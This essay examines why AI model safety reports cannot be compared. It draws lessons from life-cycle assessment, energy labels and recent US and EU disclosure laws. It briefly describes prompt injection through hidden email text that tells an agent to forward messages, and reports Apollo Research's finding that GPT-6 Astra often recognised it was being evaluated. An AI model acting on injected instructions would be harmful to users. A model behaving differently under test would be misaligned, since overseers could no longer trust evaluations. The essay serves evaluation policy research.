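# Making AI safety disclosures comparable: lessons from life-cycle assessment and energy labels

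## Safety reports, life-cycle assessment and energy labels

Companies that develop large AI models publish a document with each major release that describes how they tested the model, which risks they found and what safeguards they added. Developers call these documents system cards or model cards, and we use "model report" for both. Customers read these reports when they choose a model, and regulators read them when they decide whether a model needs closer attention. Both often want to know which of two models is safer on the risk that concerns them.

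Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to read its customers' email but worries about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent will process and the agent obeys it. For example, invisible text in an email might tell the agent to forward last month's messages. The bank has two model reports from the same week, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These reports are easier to compare than most, because the same outside firm, Gray Swan, ran much the same test for both companies. Even so, one version of the test had 1,804 attacks and the other 1,810. Gray Swan also tested the Claude models without the safeguards Anthropic built specifically against prompt injection, but tested Astra with safeguards on. OpenAI reports an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts against Astra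 succeeds. If the figure for Claude were different, the bank could not tell how much of the difference came from the model, the attacks or the safeguards.

The bank lacks comparability, meaning that a difference between two reported results reflects the models rather than how they were tested or described. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that put 101,843 results on 5,816 models into a common format, readers cannot reliably compare results across sources or trace a summary claim back to its evidence. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) counted 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Usage information alone had 97 different names.

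Life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal, had the same problem with comparability half a century ago. Refrigerator energy labels show how easy comparison can become when every manufacturer has to run the same test. Nobody appears to have applied life-cycle assessment in full to AI safety disclosures, so the parallels are inferences, and some of them do not hold.

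### What a model report contains

Anthropic's report is more than 200 pages long and covers catastrophic risks, cyberattack skills, responses to harmful requests, the safety of agents, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's welfare, and general capabilities. Most of its safety evidence takes four forms.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and anyone with the questions can run them on a rival model. But a good score does not show that a model could help someone build a working weapon. Anthropic plans to drop another of its biology benchmarks, which tests whether a model can get dangerous DNA orders past screening, because it doubts that the scores reflect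 whether the designs would work.

In red-teaming, people test what harm a model could do. Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and then rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another rated it 0. When raters disagree this much, changing the panel could easily change the result more than changing the model.

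A human uplift study measures how much better people do a task with the model than without it. One exercise in the Anthropic report comes close to this. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the teams included plant-disease specialists and three did not, and the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from which group. That is striking, but all the teams had the model, so the comparison does not show how much the model helped. The report relies on the participants' opinions for that, and seven of nine thought the task impossible without the model. A strict uplift trial would have had some teams attempt the task without it.

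The last kind of evidence comes from tests of safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use or behaviour, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. Anthropic gave its coding agent 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones, ten times each. Without the extra filters that the product may include, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. Both figures are needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first.

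None of these results can be converted into another. Two developers can honestly answer the same question about biological weapons, one with a benchmark score and the other with the findings of an expert panel.

### Life-cycle assessment

In 1969 the Coca-Cola Company had the Midwest Research Institute calculate the resources, emissions and waste associated with different drink containers. Coca-Cola never published the study. The institute did a follow-up for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1974. In *Life Cycle Assessment*, Guinée, Heijungs and colleagues (2011) trace the current method to the 1974 study and a similar Swiss one. They write that firms repeatedly used such assessments to support market claims in the 1970s and 1980s, but had no common method, and results differed greatly even for the same product. Some disputes, such as those over diapers and cups, continued after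 the 1980s, and Ensia (2020) found that the one over cups was still going on.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) took up life-cycle assessment in 1994. It published the current edition of its framework standard, ISO 14040, in 2006 and confirmed it in 2022 (ISO, 2006). *Environmental management* (2023), a draft national standard from the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality, reproduces the English text. ISO 14040 divides an assessment into four phases. The standard's own example, drying hands with paper towels or with an air dryer, is used below to illustrate all four, with invented figures.

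In the first phase, goal and scope, whoever carries out the study states its purpose, its intended readers and whether it will support a public claim that one product beats another. They also choose the functional unit, which is the quantity of service to which all results refer. The unit here is 1,000 pairs of dried hands, because one machine dries far more hands than one towel. They then set the system boundary, which defines what the study includes and leaves out, and choose an allocation rule for dividing a burden between products that share it. For example, if a paper mill sells surplus heat to a nearby town, they need a rule for how much of the mill's pollution to assign to the heat.

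In the second phase, inventory analysis, the analysts count what goes in and what comes out. If each person uses two 2-gram towels, drying 1,000 pairs of hands takes 4 kilograms of paper. At 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilogram of paper, that produces 4 kilograms of carbon dioxide. A 1.5-kilowatt dryer running for 30 seconds per person uses 12.5 kilowatt-hours, which produces 3.75 kilograms at 0.3 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The dryer emits slightly less, but the result could change if the analysts drew the boundary of the study differently.

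| What the study counts | Towels (kg) | Dryer (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Making the paper and generating the electricity | 4.0 | 3.75 |
| The same, plus manufacturing the dryer | 4.0 | 4.15 |
| The same, plus landfilling the towels | 4.5 | 4.15 |
| The same, with a fifth of the mill's emissions assigned to the heat it sells | 3.7 | 4.15 |

The winner changes with every row, and there is no mistake in any of them.

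Impact assessment, the third phase, estimates the environmental effects of what the inventory lists. Rotting paper gives off methane, which warms the climate more than carbon dioxide does, so the analysts multiply the amount of each gas by a factor that converts it to a common unit (the landfill figure above already includes this conversion). They count other emissions under other categories, such as acid rain or harm to human health. The analysts could then weight the categories and add them into one score, but ISO 14040 treats this weighting as a value choice with no scientific basis. In the fourth phase, interpretation, they check whether the data are complete and whether the conclusion holds when the assumptions change. The conclusion about the hand dryer does not hold, and honest analysts would report that.

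ISO 14040 leaves nearly all these choices to the analysts. It states that there is "no single method" and that the results of two studies are comparable only if "the assumptions and context of each study are equivalent". But it requires analysts to disclose their choices, so that readers can check whether this condition is met.

### Declarations and labels

An environmental product declaration is a verified public statement of a product's life-cycle results. Jensen, Hoffman and colleagues (1997), in *Life Cycle Assessment (LCA)*, a guide for the European Environment Agency, describe it as a selection of life-cycle data printed as a set of columns or a profile. Any product can have a declaration, whatever its results, whereas an ecolabel goes only to the best in a category. Declarations follow product category rules, which specify in advance how everyone must calculate the results for one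 kind of product. For windows, the rules might fix the functional unit at one square metre for 25 years, list the stages to include and prescribe the allocation. Two manufacturers who follow the same rules therefore make the same choices. However, the rule books have multiplied, so manufacturers may be following different rules.

An energy label is narrower than a life-cycle assessment and much less detailed. In the European Union, a new refrigerator carries a coloured scale from A to G and a figure for its yearly electricity use. The grade comes from a laboratory test under set conditions, such as room temperature, and a formula that converts the measurement into a letter. Shoppers can use the label without knowing about the test or the formula. The label leaves out most of what a life-cycle assessment would include, such as the steel in the cabinet and what happens to the refrigerant when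 the appliance is scrapped.

These instruments differ mainly in how much they specify before measurement begins. ISO 14040 sets a procedure, a declaration adds rules for one product category, and a label specifies a single test with grades. Each step makes comparison easier but narrows the claim. It also makes manufacturers more tempted to design for the test, since shoppers who see only the grade will pay only for a better grade.

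Most of a model report does not reach the first step. Developers have no shared procedure for stating the unit, the boundary or the allocation, even when they use the same test. The Gray Swan benchmark is unusual because it is almost a label-style test but has no rule about whether the safeguards should be on.

### Where the parallel holds and where it fails

The history of life-cycle assessment is the strongest reason to take the comparison seriously. For about twenty years, it was roughly where AI safety testing is now. Companies with something to sell commissioned the studies and used whatever method suited them, so readers could not tell whether results differed because of the methods or the products. Progress came from identifying the choices of method and requiring people to declare them. AI developers could do the same now, without any advance in the science of testing.

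We should not expect too much from standardisation, because AI models resemble immature technologies more than they resemble windows. Woods-Robinson, Abeynayaka and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and consensus*, polled specialists on six disputed questions about assessing technologies that are not yet on the market, including whether to standardise the assessments. The specialists split nearly evenly on all six. The paper lists overconfidence in comparability among the drawbacks of standards, since people stop checking whether two studies match once both follow the same standard.

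Life-cycle assessments and safety reports also measure different kinds of things. Carbon dioxide is a physical quantity, so emissions from a mill and a power station can be added together. Safety against misuse depends on adversaries who search for weak spots. If an attack worked 1% of the time and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ, or about 14% for 15 attempts and 63% for 100. Real attackers do better than that, because they learn from failures and share what works. Anthropic notes that models used as targets in Gray Swan's competitions typically do worse on the resulting benchmark, because people tailored the attacks to them. A success rate therefore describes a model together with a particular set of attackers, rather than the model alone.

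A safety grade may not describe the product a buyer ends up using. Manufacturers do not normally change a refrigerator's compressor after selling it, but AI developers revise models, filters and instructions after release, and sometimes the tests too. OpenAI published its report on September 3 and had amended it on three separate days by September 29, once to correct health scores that came from a misconfigured evaluation. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may describe later versions than the ones it first released. Anthropic sells one set of model weights (the numbers that training produces) as Fable 5.1, which has strict safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5.1, which has looser ones and is for vetted customers. A grade for "the model" would therefore be ambiguous even before any revisions.

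A third difference is that a language model may recognise a test without anyone having intended it to, whereas an appliance can respond to a test only if an engineer built it to. Apollo Research, an outside group that examined Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model's written reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. An energy test would have the same problem if a refrigerator could detect the laboratory about half the time and testers could not tell whether it ran differently as a result.

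Life-cycle assessment also provides less than a regulator may need. Its results are relative to the functional unit, and according to the ISO text in the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality draft, they do not predict risks, safety margins or whether thresholds are crossed. Similarly, Jensen and colleagues write that a study used in marketing cannot establish that a product is environmentally friendly, only that it is better than another in certain respects on stated criteria. Much of Anthropic's report is about thresholds, such as whether Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon (Anthropic judges that it could not). A comparison could show that one model is safer than another even if both are too dangerous to release.

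### Evaluations in place of standards

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) raises a strong objection to borrowing from product regulation. It defines a standard as an agreed way of carrying out a technical process, which experts develop and a recognised body usually approves. Abdu and Jacobs argue that evaluations in other fields check whether something meets a standard that people have already deliberated over and accepted, whereas in AI the evaluations come first and then replace the standard in political discussion. Since there is little consensus on which evaluation suits which purpose, a company can choose evaluations that favour it, and the choice looks neutral because people speak of evaluations as if they were standards.

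Abdu and Jacobs cite, among other examples, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He described AI testing as in its infancy compared with the testing of aircraft and cars, and asked for public funding for measurement. In their reading, the comparison with aircraft makes evaluation seem the proper way to govern AI, and the immaturity of the tests gives a reason to delay regulation.

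They argue that making evaluations more like standards would not help by itself. Every evaluation contains decisions about whose safety counts and which harms are worth measuring, and a more official look would make those decisions harder to see. They do want real standards in the long run, but they want experts in the relevant harms and the people affected to take part before anyone chooses the tests.

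Abdu and Jacobs draw too sharp a contrast with other fields. Life-cycle studies began some 25 years before ISO took up the subject, and companies used them in the way Abdu and Jacobs describe. A field can therefore start with self-serving evaluations and develop better ones, though in this case it took decades and only partly succeeded. Their objection is strong against an A-to-G grade for AI safety, which would rely on people's trust in refrigerator labels before anyone had agreed on what an A means. It is much weaker against a rule that developers must state their unit, boundary and test conditions, because such a rule exposes the choices that Abdu and Jacobs say are hidden.

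Under ISO 14040, a company that wants to claim publicly that its product is environmentally better than a rival's must first submit its life-cycle assessment to a critical review. The reviewers can check the methods and data but cannot validate the goals the company chose. Similarly, a bank could use results from a common prompt-injection test to see which agent is harder to hijack, but not to judge whether prompt injection was the risk that most needed a common rule.

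## What developers disclose today and why it cannot be compared

For years, developers published safety information about their models voluntarily. California has required some of it since January 2026, New York and Illinois will follow in 2027, and the European Union has a code of practice that goes further in some respects. The bank from the previous section still can't compare two model reports, because the laws list topics to cover but let developers choose the tests, the units and most of the format.

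### What the laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). The law covers "frontier developers", those that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties.

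Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report gives the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Only the last two have much to do with safety. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their safety framework. This public document describes the company's approach to ten matters, such as the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, the measures it then takes and the security of its model weights. A company may include its transparency report in its system card, so developers that already published system cards could largely keep their existing practice.

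Suppose one developer writes that its model scored below the company's own threshold on three biology benchmarks, and another writes that a panel of biologists found its model to be of "limited" help in planning an attack. Both have summarised an assessment and its results, as the law requires. A reader learns that each company is satisfied with its model by its own standard, but not how the two models compare.

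California's legislators seem to have wanted more than this. The law's opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the duties that follow contain no standard. The law only encourages developers to match industry best practice. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment.

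SB 53 could have made developers declare their choices, as ISO 14040 does, with very little loss of flexibility. There is a decent argument for regulating lightly, since a law that prescribed the biology benchmark Anthropic now plans to drop would continue to require it. But that argument concerns prescribing a test, and it gives little reason not to make developers describe the test they used.

SB 53 also leaves out risks that many readers want to know about. The catastrophic risks it covers have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. An email agent that leaks a few thousand customers' messages falls far below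 these thresholds. The two companies hoping to sell the bank an agent therefore publish prompt injection results voluntarily, if at all.

Regulators receive somewhat more information than the public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the law again sets no method for measuring anything in them. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, provided they explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the originals for five years.

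New York and Illinois copied most of this. The table compares what the three laws require of large developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Published with each new model | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The same | The same, in a machine-readable format |
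| Required test, unit or scale | None | None | None |
| Possible route to a common format | Encouragement to follow best practice | A state office may consider further reporting requirements | Machine-readable summaries |

Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws align. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard for compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The difference is important to a company's lawyers, but even fully harmonized laws would do little to help a reader compare two models, because developers could meet the same requirement for summaries by summarizing different tests.

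Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Its wording is slightly stricter than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, while California requires only a description of how the developer approaches it. The more promising difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. That could let New York introduce a common format without another vote in the legislature, though nothing obliges the office to do so. As of November 2026, the office's visible work was more basic. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI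 Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that it had opened registration for large developers, with a deadline of January 1. The statement they must file identifies the company, its addresses, owners and contacts, and contains no test results.

Illinois goes furthest on format. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires the summaries in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims". This is an improvement on a long PDF, but the law doesn't say what the fields should be. One company could record a biology result as "expert panel, median 2" and another as "benchmark accuracy, 0.58", and a computer could read both files but not match the entries. Companies probably won't settle on the same labels by chance, given that Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 section names in existing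 documentation.

Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that these audits check companies against their own standards. A developer with strict standards and one with lax standards could therefore both pass, so the audits do not make their claims comparable.

The European Union comes closest to asking for test conditions. The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, developers of the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a model report that explains, among other things, how they ran and scored their evaluations. The public gets at most a summary, and only so far as publication is necessary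 to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office might be able to compare several of these reports, which customers can't do, but the chapter doesn't prescribe a particular benchmark or a common scale, so the office would still be comparing tests that each company chose for itself.

### What 100,000 published results leave out

The broadest evidence on current practice comes from *Evaluation Cards*, the project that put more than 100,000 results into a common format. It covers 635 benchmarks, including mathematics and coding, so its figures describe AI evaluation in general, not just safety testing. People often quote three of these figures, and each is easy to misread.

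Of the project's 50,461 entries, each of which combines one model, one benchmark and one way of scoring, 96.5% lack information needed to rerun the test. For most benchmarks, the project looks for only two settings: the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. The maximum length is missing from 95.6% of entries and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the project also looks for the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent's run, and none of those entries has either.

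Such settings could easily change a safety result. If a tester cuts the model off after a few hundred words, it may stop before the dangerous part of its answer and get a reassuring score. Developers report fewer of these settings than third parties do. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark where the project had results from both, third parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers supplied none.

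Even so, the 96.5% figure probably makes the field look more secretive than it is. The project gathers results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, so it may miss a setting that a developer mentions only in the prose of a 200-page report. The project's measure of documentation should be read with the same caution. The median benchmark has 10.7% of the desired fields, or about three out of 28. That score is low partly because much of the information comes from automatically generated descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have so far.

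The second figure is that only one party has reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. Hardly anyone repeats anyone else's measurement, so a reader cannot tell whether a second tester would have got the same result. The party reporting is usually an outsider, not the developer. Developers are the only source in 15.1% of cases for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

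The 0.8% for safety is less encouraging than it looks. Developers keep some of their most sensitive tests private, so outsiders, including leaderboard operators and rival developers, cannot run them. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, for instance, includes a test made up of 33 unpublished questions about biological weapons.

The third figure measures disagreement between organisations that reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. Their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups of results (51.9%), drawn from a collection of over 100,000. The project also found a divergence above the threshold in only 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporting party. This rate is probably lower because most of those pairs have no metric that two organisations both used, so their scores could not be compared. The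 51.9% figure comes from a small sample, and it may overstate disagreement if people are more inclined to repeat a test when they doubt the original result.

A gap above 5% can come from chance rather than a difference in method. The project applies the same threshold to every benchmark and makes no allowance for this. Two answers that change between runs move the score on a 33-question test by six percentage points, but the same gap would be hard to explain by chance on a test with several thousand questions.

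*Evaluation Cards* is most useful for a simpler problem, which is that a benchmark's name often doesn't identify the test. For example, it traces GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH to the advanced section of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis. A reader who saw only the name might assume that the score covered the whole of a well-known mathematics benchmark, or compare it with a rival model's score on a different section without realizing that the tests differed.

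### Three reports on chemical and biological tests

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked every chemical and biological benchmark in three safety reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a checklist of what a reader needs to know about such a test. The reports were OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers usually judged each benchmark separately, then all three settled disagreements together and sent their findings to the companies for comment.

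Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met in full or in part by at least one report, and eight of those were met in full. No single test met that many. OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for longer questions on biological risk. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. So together the companies already knew how to report most of the items on the checklist, but each had left out some that another included.

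All three reports included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models solve problems in laboratory work with viruses, so their results on it should have been easy to compare.

| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model had to do | Pick the one correct answer | Pick every correct answer | Pick the one correct answer |
| Human experts' score | Given | Given | Not given |
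| Labelled confidence interval | Not given | Not given | Given |

Picking every correct answer is much harder, and the choice of format affected how the models compared. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests that the new model was no better at virology. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The easier version may have been too easy to separate them. OpenAI was open about the format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. But readers of the report had no reason to suspect that o3 had improved on o1.

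Anthropic reported a score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The figure to compare it with is probably o3's 44%, because Anthropic used the harder version of the test in 2025 and seems likely to have done so again. Readers could still make the same mistake and compare it with o3's 59%, which would make it look as if models had made no progress in virology in almost a year and a half.

Leaving out the human score can mislead just as badly. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its chart showed a modest improvement on each test. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts from other publications. On that comparison the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, which is a far more worrying picture from the same results. (It is a slightly unfair one for the virology test, where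 the humans had faced the harder version.)

No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question, and none stated concretely what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. None fully described its elicitation, which is the effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do, such as prompting, tools and computing budget. This last omission makes results especially hard to compare, because a low score might mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that the testers didn't try very hard to find it, and a company that tries harder will make its own model look more dangerous.

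Developers have some good reasons to withhold details. Elicitation details could help an attacker or a competitor, and published test questions can end up in the next model's training data, which invalidates the test. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single redacted example and letting an independent party see the full elicitation details and publicly vouch for them. This seems sensible, though most readers would have to trust the third party's judgement.

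The comparison covers only three reports and one type of evidence, and excludes red-teaming and human uplift studies. All three researchers who applied the checklist had helped to write it, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. But Reed and colleagues picked these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the average report at the time was probably worse.

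Their overall impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time, and the September 2026 reports from Anthropic and OpenAI include much of the detail they wanted, such as how many requests a test used and whether filters were on. This detail lets a careful reader notice that the two companies' prompt-injection tests used different safeguards, but it doesn't make the tests comparable. A report could meet every item on a transparency checklist and still describe a test that nobody else has run.

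### Grading the companies instead

A reader who cannot compare the models might turn to organisations that grade the companies. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades. Both assessments have an advantage over model reports because, in each, one group applies the same criteria to every company.

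But these ratings mostly compare policies and disclosure. A score for a safety framework measures the quality of the company's written plan, not whether staff follow it or how the resulting model behaves when someone attacks it. The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and includes some test results, but much of it covers areas such as governance and how openly a company shares information. Using these ratings to compare models would be a bit like choosing a refrigerator by grading each manufacturer's environmental policy. The grade might indicate which firms take the environment seriously, and a shopper with nothing else to go on could reasonably use it, but a firm with a poor policy can still make an efficient refrigerator.

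Grading disclosure can even mislead readers. A company that searches hard for dangerous behaviour and publishes what it finds will earn credit for openness, but its report will make the model look alarming. A company that barely searches will lose marks for its policies but have nothing alarming to publish. The grades then conflict with the published findings, and readers cannot tell which to believe without knowing how hard each company searched.

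A company's grade also covers all its products. A rating of Anthropic, for example, does not distinguish Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1, although their safeguards differ and a buyer or regulator would want a safety rating to reflect that difference.

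## Choosing the question and the unit of comparison

Anyone comparing two models should first write down the claim the comparison has to support. It should be specific enough to test, such as "Agent A is less likely than agent B to leak a customer's messages while it handles a bank's email," rather than "Model A is safer than model B," which is too vague. Most of a 200-page model report is irrelevant to the narrower claim.

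A buyer such as the bank only needs to rank the models on one job, so its test can be too easy or too hard as long as it is equally so for both models. A regulator who applies a threshold, such as the ability to give expert-level help with a biological weapon, needs each model's score to be accurate. If a test understates every model's ability by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but a dangerous model may score below the threshold. A claim about a trend, for instance that this year's models resist attack better than last year's, requires the same test in both years, even if people have since invented better attacks.

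Release decisions are harder because the developer wants to know what will change if it releases the model, and that depends partly on what people can already get elsewhere. In life-cycle assessment, a study of this kind of question is called "consequential". *Life Cycle Assessment: Principles and Practice* (2006), a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, uses green electricity as an example. An "attributional" study compares its pollution with that of conventional power. A consequential study also considers that green power may be scarce, in which case one customer's switch leaves another with conventional power. Similarly, a developer that makes its model refuse more may only send attackers to a rival's model. This effect matters a great deal for a release decision or a government policy, but hardly at all to the bank.

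The guide advises analysts to choose the question before collecting data, partly because the question determines how accurate the data must be. Estimates may be accurate enough for a company's internal decision but not for a public claim. In the most famous dispute in life-cycle assessment, the two sides funded studies of different questions, and each side's results favored it.

### Diapers and cups

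Around 1990, US states were considering taxes and bans on disposable diapers, which many people blamed for filling landfills. *Diapers* (Lehrburger, Mullen and Jones, 1991), a study for the companies that launder cloth diapers, reports that ten states proposed bans in 1990 alone. Procter & Gamble, the largest maker of disposables, had already commissioned a rival study, Arthur D. Little's *Disposable versus Reusable Diapers* (1990). The paper industry paid for a third, by the consultants Franklin Associates.

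| | Arthur D. Little | Franklin Associates | Lehrburger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Procter & Gamble | American Paper Institute's diaper manufacturers | National Association of Diaper Services |
| Cloth diapers per change | 1.9 | 1.79 | 1.72 |
| Uses per cloth diaper | 90 | 92.5 | 167 |
| Lower water use | Disposables | Disposables | Cloth from a diaper service, but not cloth washed at home |

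The two reports disagreed most sharply about energy. Arthur D. Little found that cloth diapers used more than three times as much energy as disposables, while Lehrburger and colleagues found that disposables used 70% more than cloth. The results are hard to compare directly because Arthur D. Little reported them for a child's weekly needs, and Lehrburger and colleagues for 1,000 diaper changes. But Arthur D. Little assumed 85 cloth diapers a week at 1.9 per change, or about 45 changes, so its figures can be converted to the same unit.

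| Energy per 1,000 changes, in millions of British thermal units | Disposable | Cloth |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur D. Little, converted | 0.52 | 1.76 |
| Lehrburger and colleagues | 3.46 | 2.03 |

The studies' figures for cloth are nearly the same, but their figures for disposables differ by a factor of more than six. Lehrburger and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the system boundary. They counted the energy needed to make the plastics and other materials, as well as the energy content of the oil and gas that become plastic. They say Arthur D. Little left out several of these manufacturing steps and apparently also subtracted the energy that paper mills generate from their own waste wood.

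The assumptions in the first table don't explain the conflict over energy, though they got plenty of attention at the time and some were flimsy. Lehrburger and colleagues based their figure of 1.8 cloth diapers per change at home on four earlier studies and their own "personal experience", and their lower figure for diaper services on a survey that the services gave to their own customers. But if we put Arthur D. Little's 1.9 diapers per change and 90 uses per diaper into the cloth industry's study, the energy for cloth rises from 2.03 million to about 2.8 million units, still well below the 3.46 million for disposables.

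The studies also answered different questions. Lehrburger's first report for the diaper services, in 1988, covered only solid waste. Cloth diapers produce far less of it, and even Procter & Gamble's consultant, Arthur D. Little, agreed. It estimated that disposables produce over 90 times as much waste after use as cloth. Lehrburger and colleagues put the figure at about eight times, because they counted sewage sludge from washing cloth diapers. When Arthur D. Little looked beyond waste, it found neither product clearly better for the environment, but it still favoured disposables overall, partly because of health and cost. The cost comparison depended on whether parents' time was counted. Disposables cost $10.31 a week and cloth cost $7.47, or $16.92 if parents' time at home was valued at $6 an hour.

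*Life cycle analysis* (Ayres, 1995) describes diapers as apparently the first major public controversy over a product's environmental effects that people tried to resolve with life-cycle assessment. The controversy was still unresolved when it was written. Ten years later, Britain's Environment Agency tried a different approach, putting makers of disposables, the reusable-diaper business and an environmental group on the same advisory board for its *Life Cycle Assessment of Disposable and Reusable Nappies in the UK*. The study found "little or nothing to choose between" disposable and reusable diapers, Nonwovens Industry (2005) reported. The manufacturers' association welcomed the result, which gave most customers no reason to switch.

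The dispute over paper and polystyrene foam cups was similar. *Life cycle assessment* (Duda and Shaw, 1997) lists in its further reading a 1990 Franklin Associates study of foam and paperboard containers, backed by a plastics industry group, the Council for Solid Waste Solutions. The chemist Martin Hocking published his own comparison in 1991, and *The Procter & Gamble Company*, a teaching case on the diaper dispute, includes a table based on his data. The heat and electricity for 1,000 cups take 3.8 kilograms of oil if the cups are paper and about 2 if they are foam. But foam is itself made from oil, and including those 2.4 kilograms, foam cups use more oil than paper ones. Paper cups add more than four times as much weight to a landfill as foam cups but take up almost exactly the same space.

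Ayres cites an estimate with much larger differences, in which making paper cups takes 36 times as much electricity as making foam cups and produces 580 times as much wastewater. The table based on Hocking's data implies ratios of about 13 and 20. Foam looks cleaner to make on both estimates, but Ayres thought the choice could still depend on disposal. Paper eventually rots in a traditional open landfill and foam doesn't, but paper loses that advantage in a sealed landfill or an incinerator, where foam is probably preferable.

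State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, soon began scrutinizing green advertising in general. In May 1990 the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that several were questioning companies, including a maker of degradable diapers and a fast-food chain that used foam containers, about their environmental claims. Ten states published guidelines that year and eleven attorneys general revised them in 1991, according to EBSCO's *Lawsuits Against Mobil Draw Attention to Green Marketing*. They wrote that "no reliable and meaningful methodology exists" for complex life-cycle comparisons, and told businesses to restrict such claims until there were federal standards.

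*Bossy States Censor Green Ads*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that companies had used scientific life-cycle analysis for years. That is true, but the attorneys general were complaining about advertising and left companies free to do the research. A company can learn a lot from a study of its own product, but the same study can mislead a shopper who sees only the conclusion. The Environmental Protection Agency guide says that the attorneys general's action, along with pressure from environmental organisations, led to the ISO standards.

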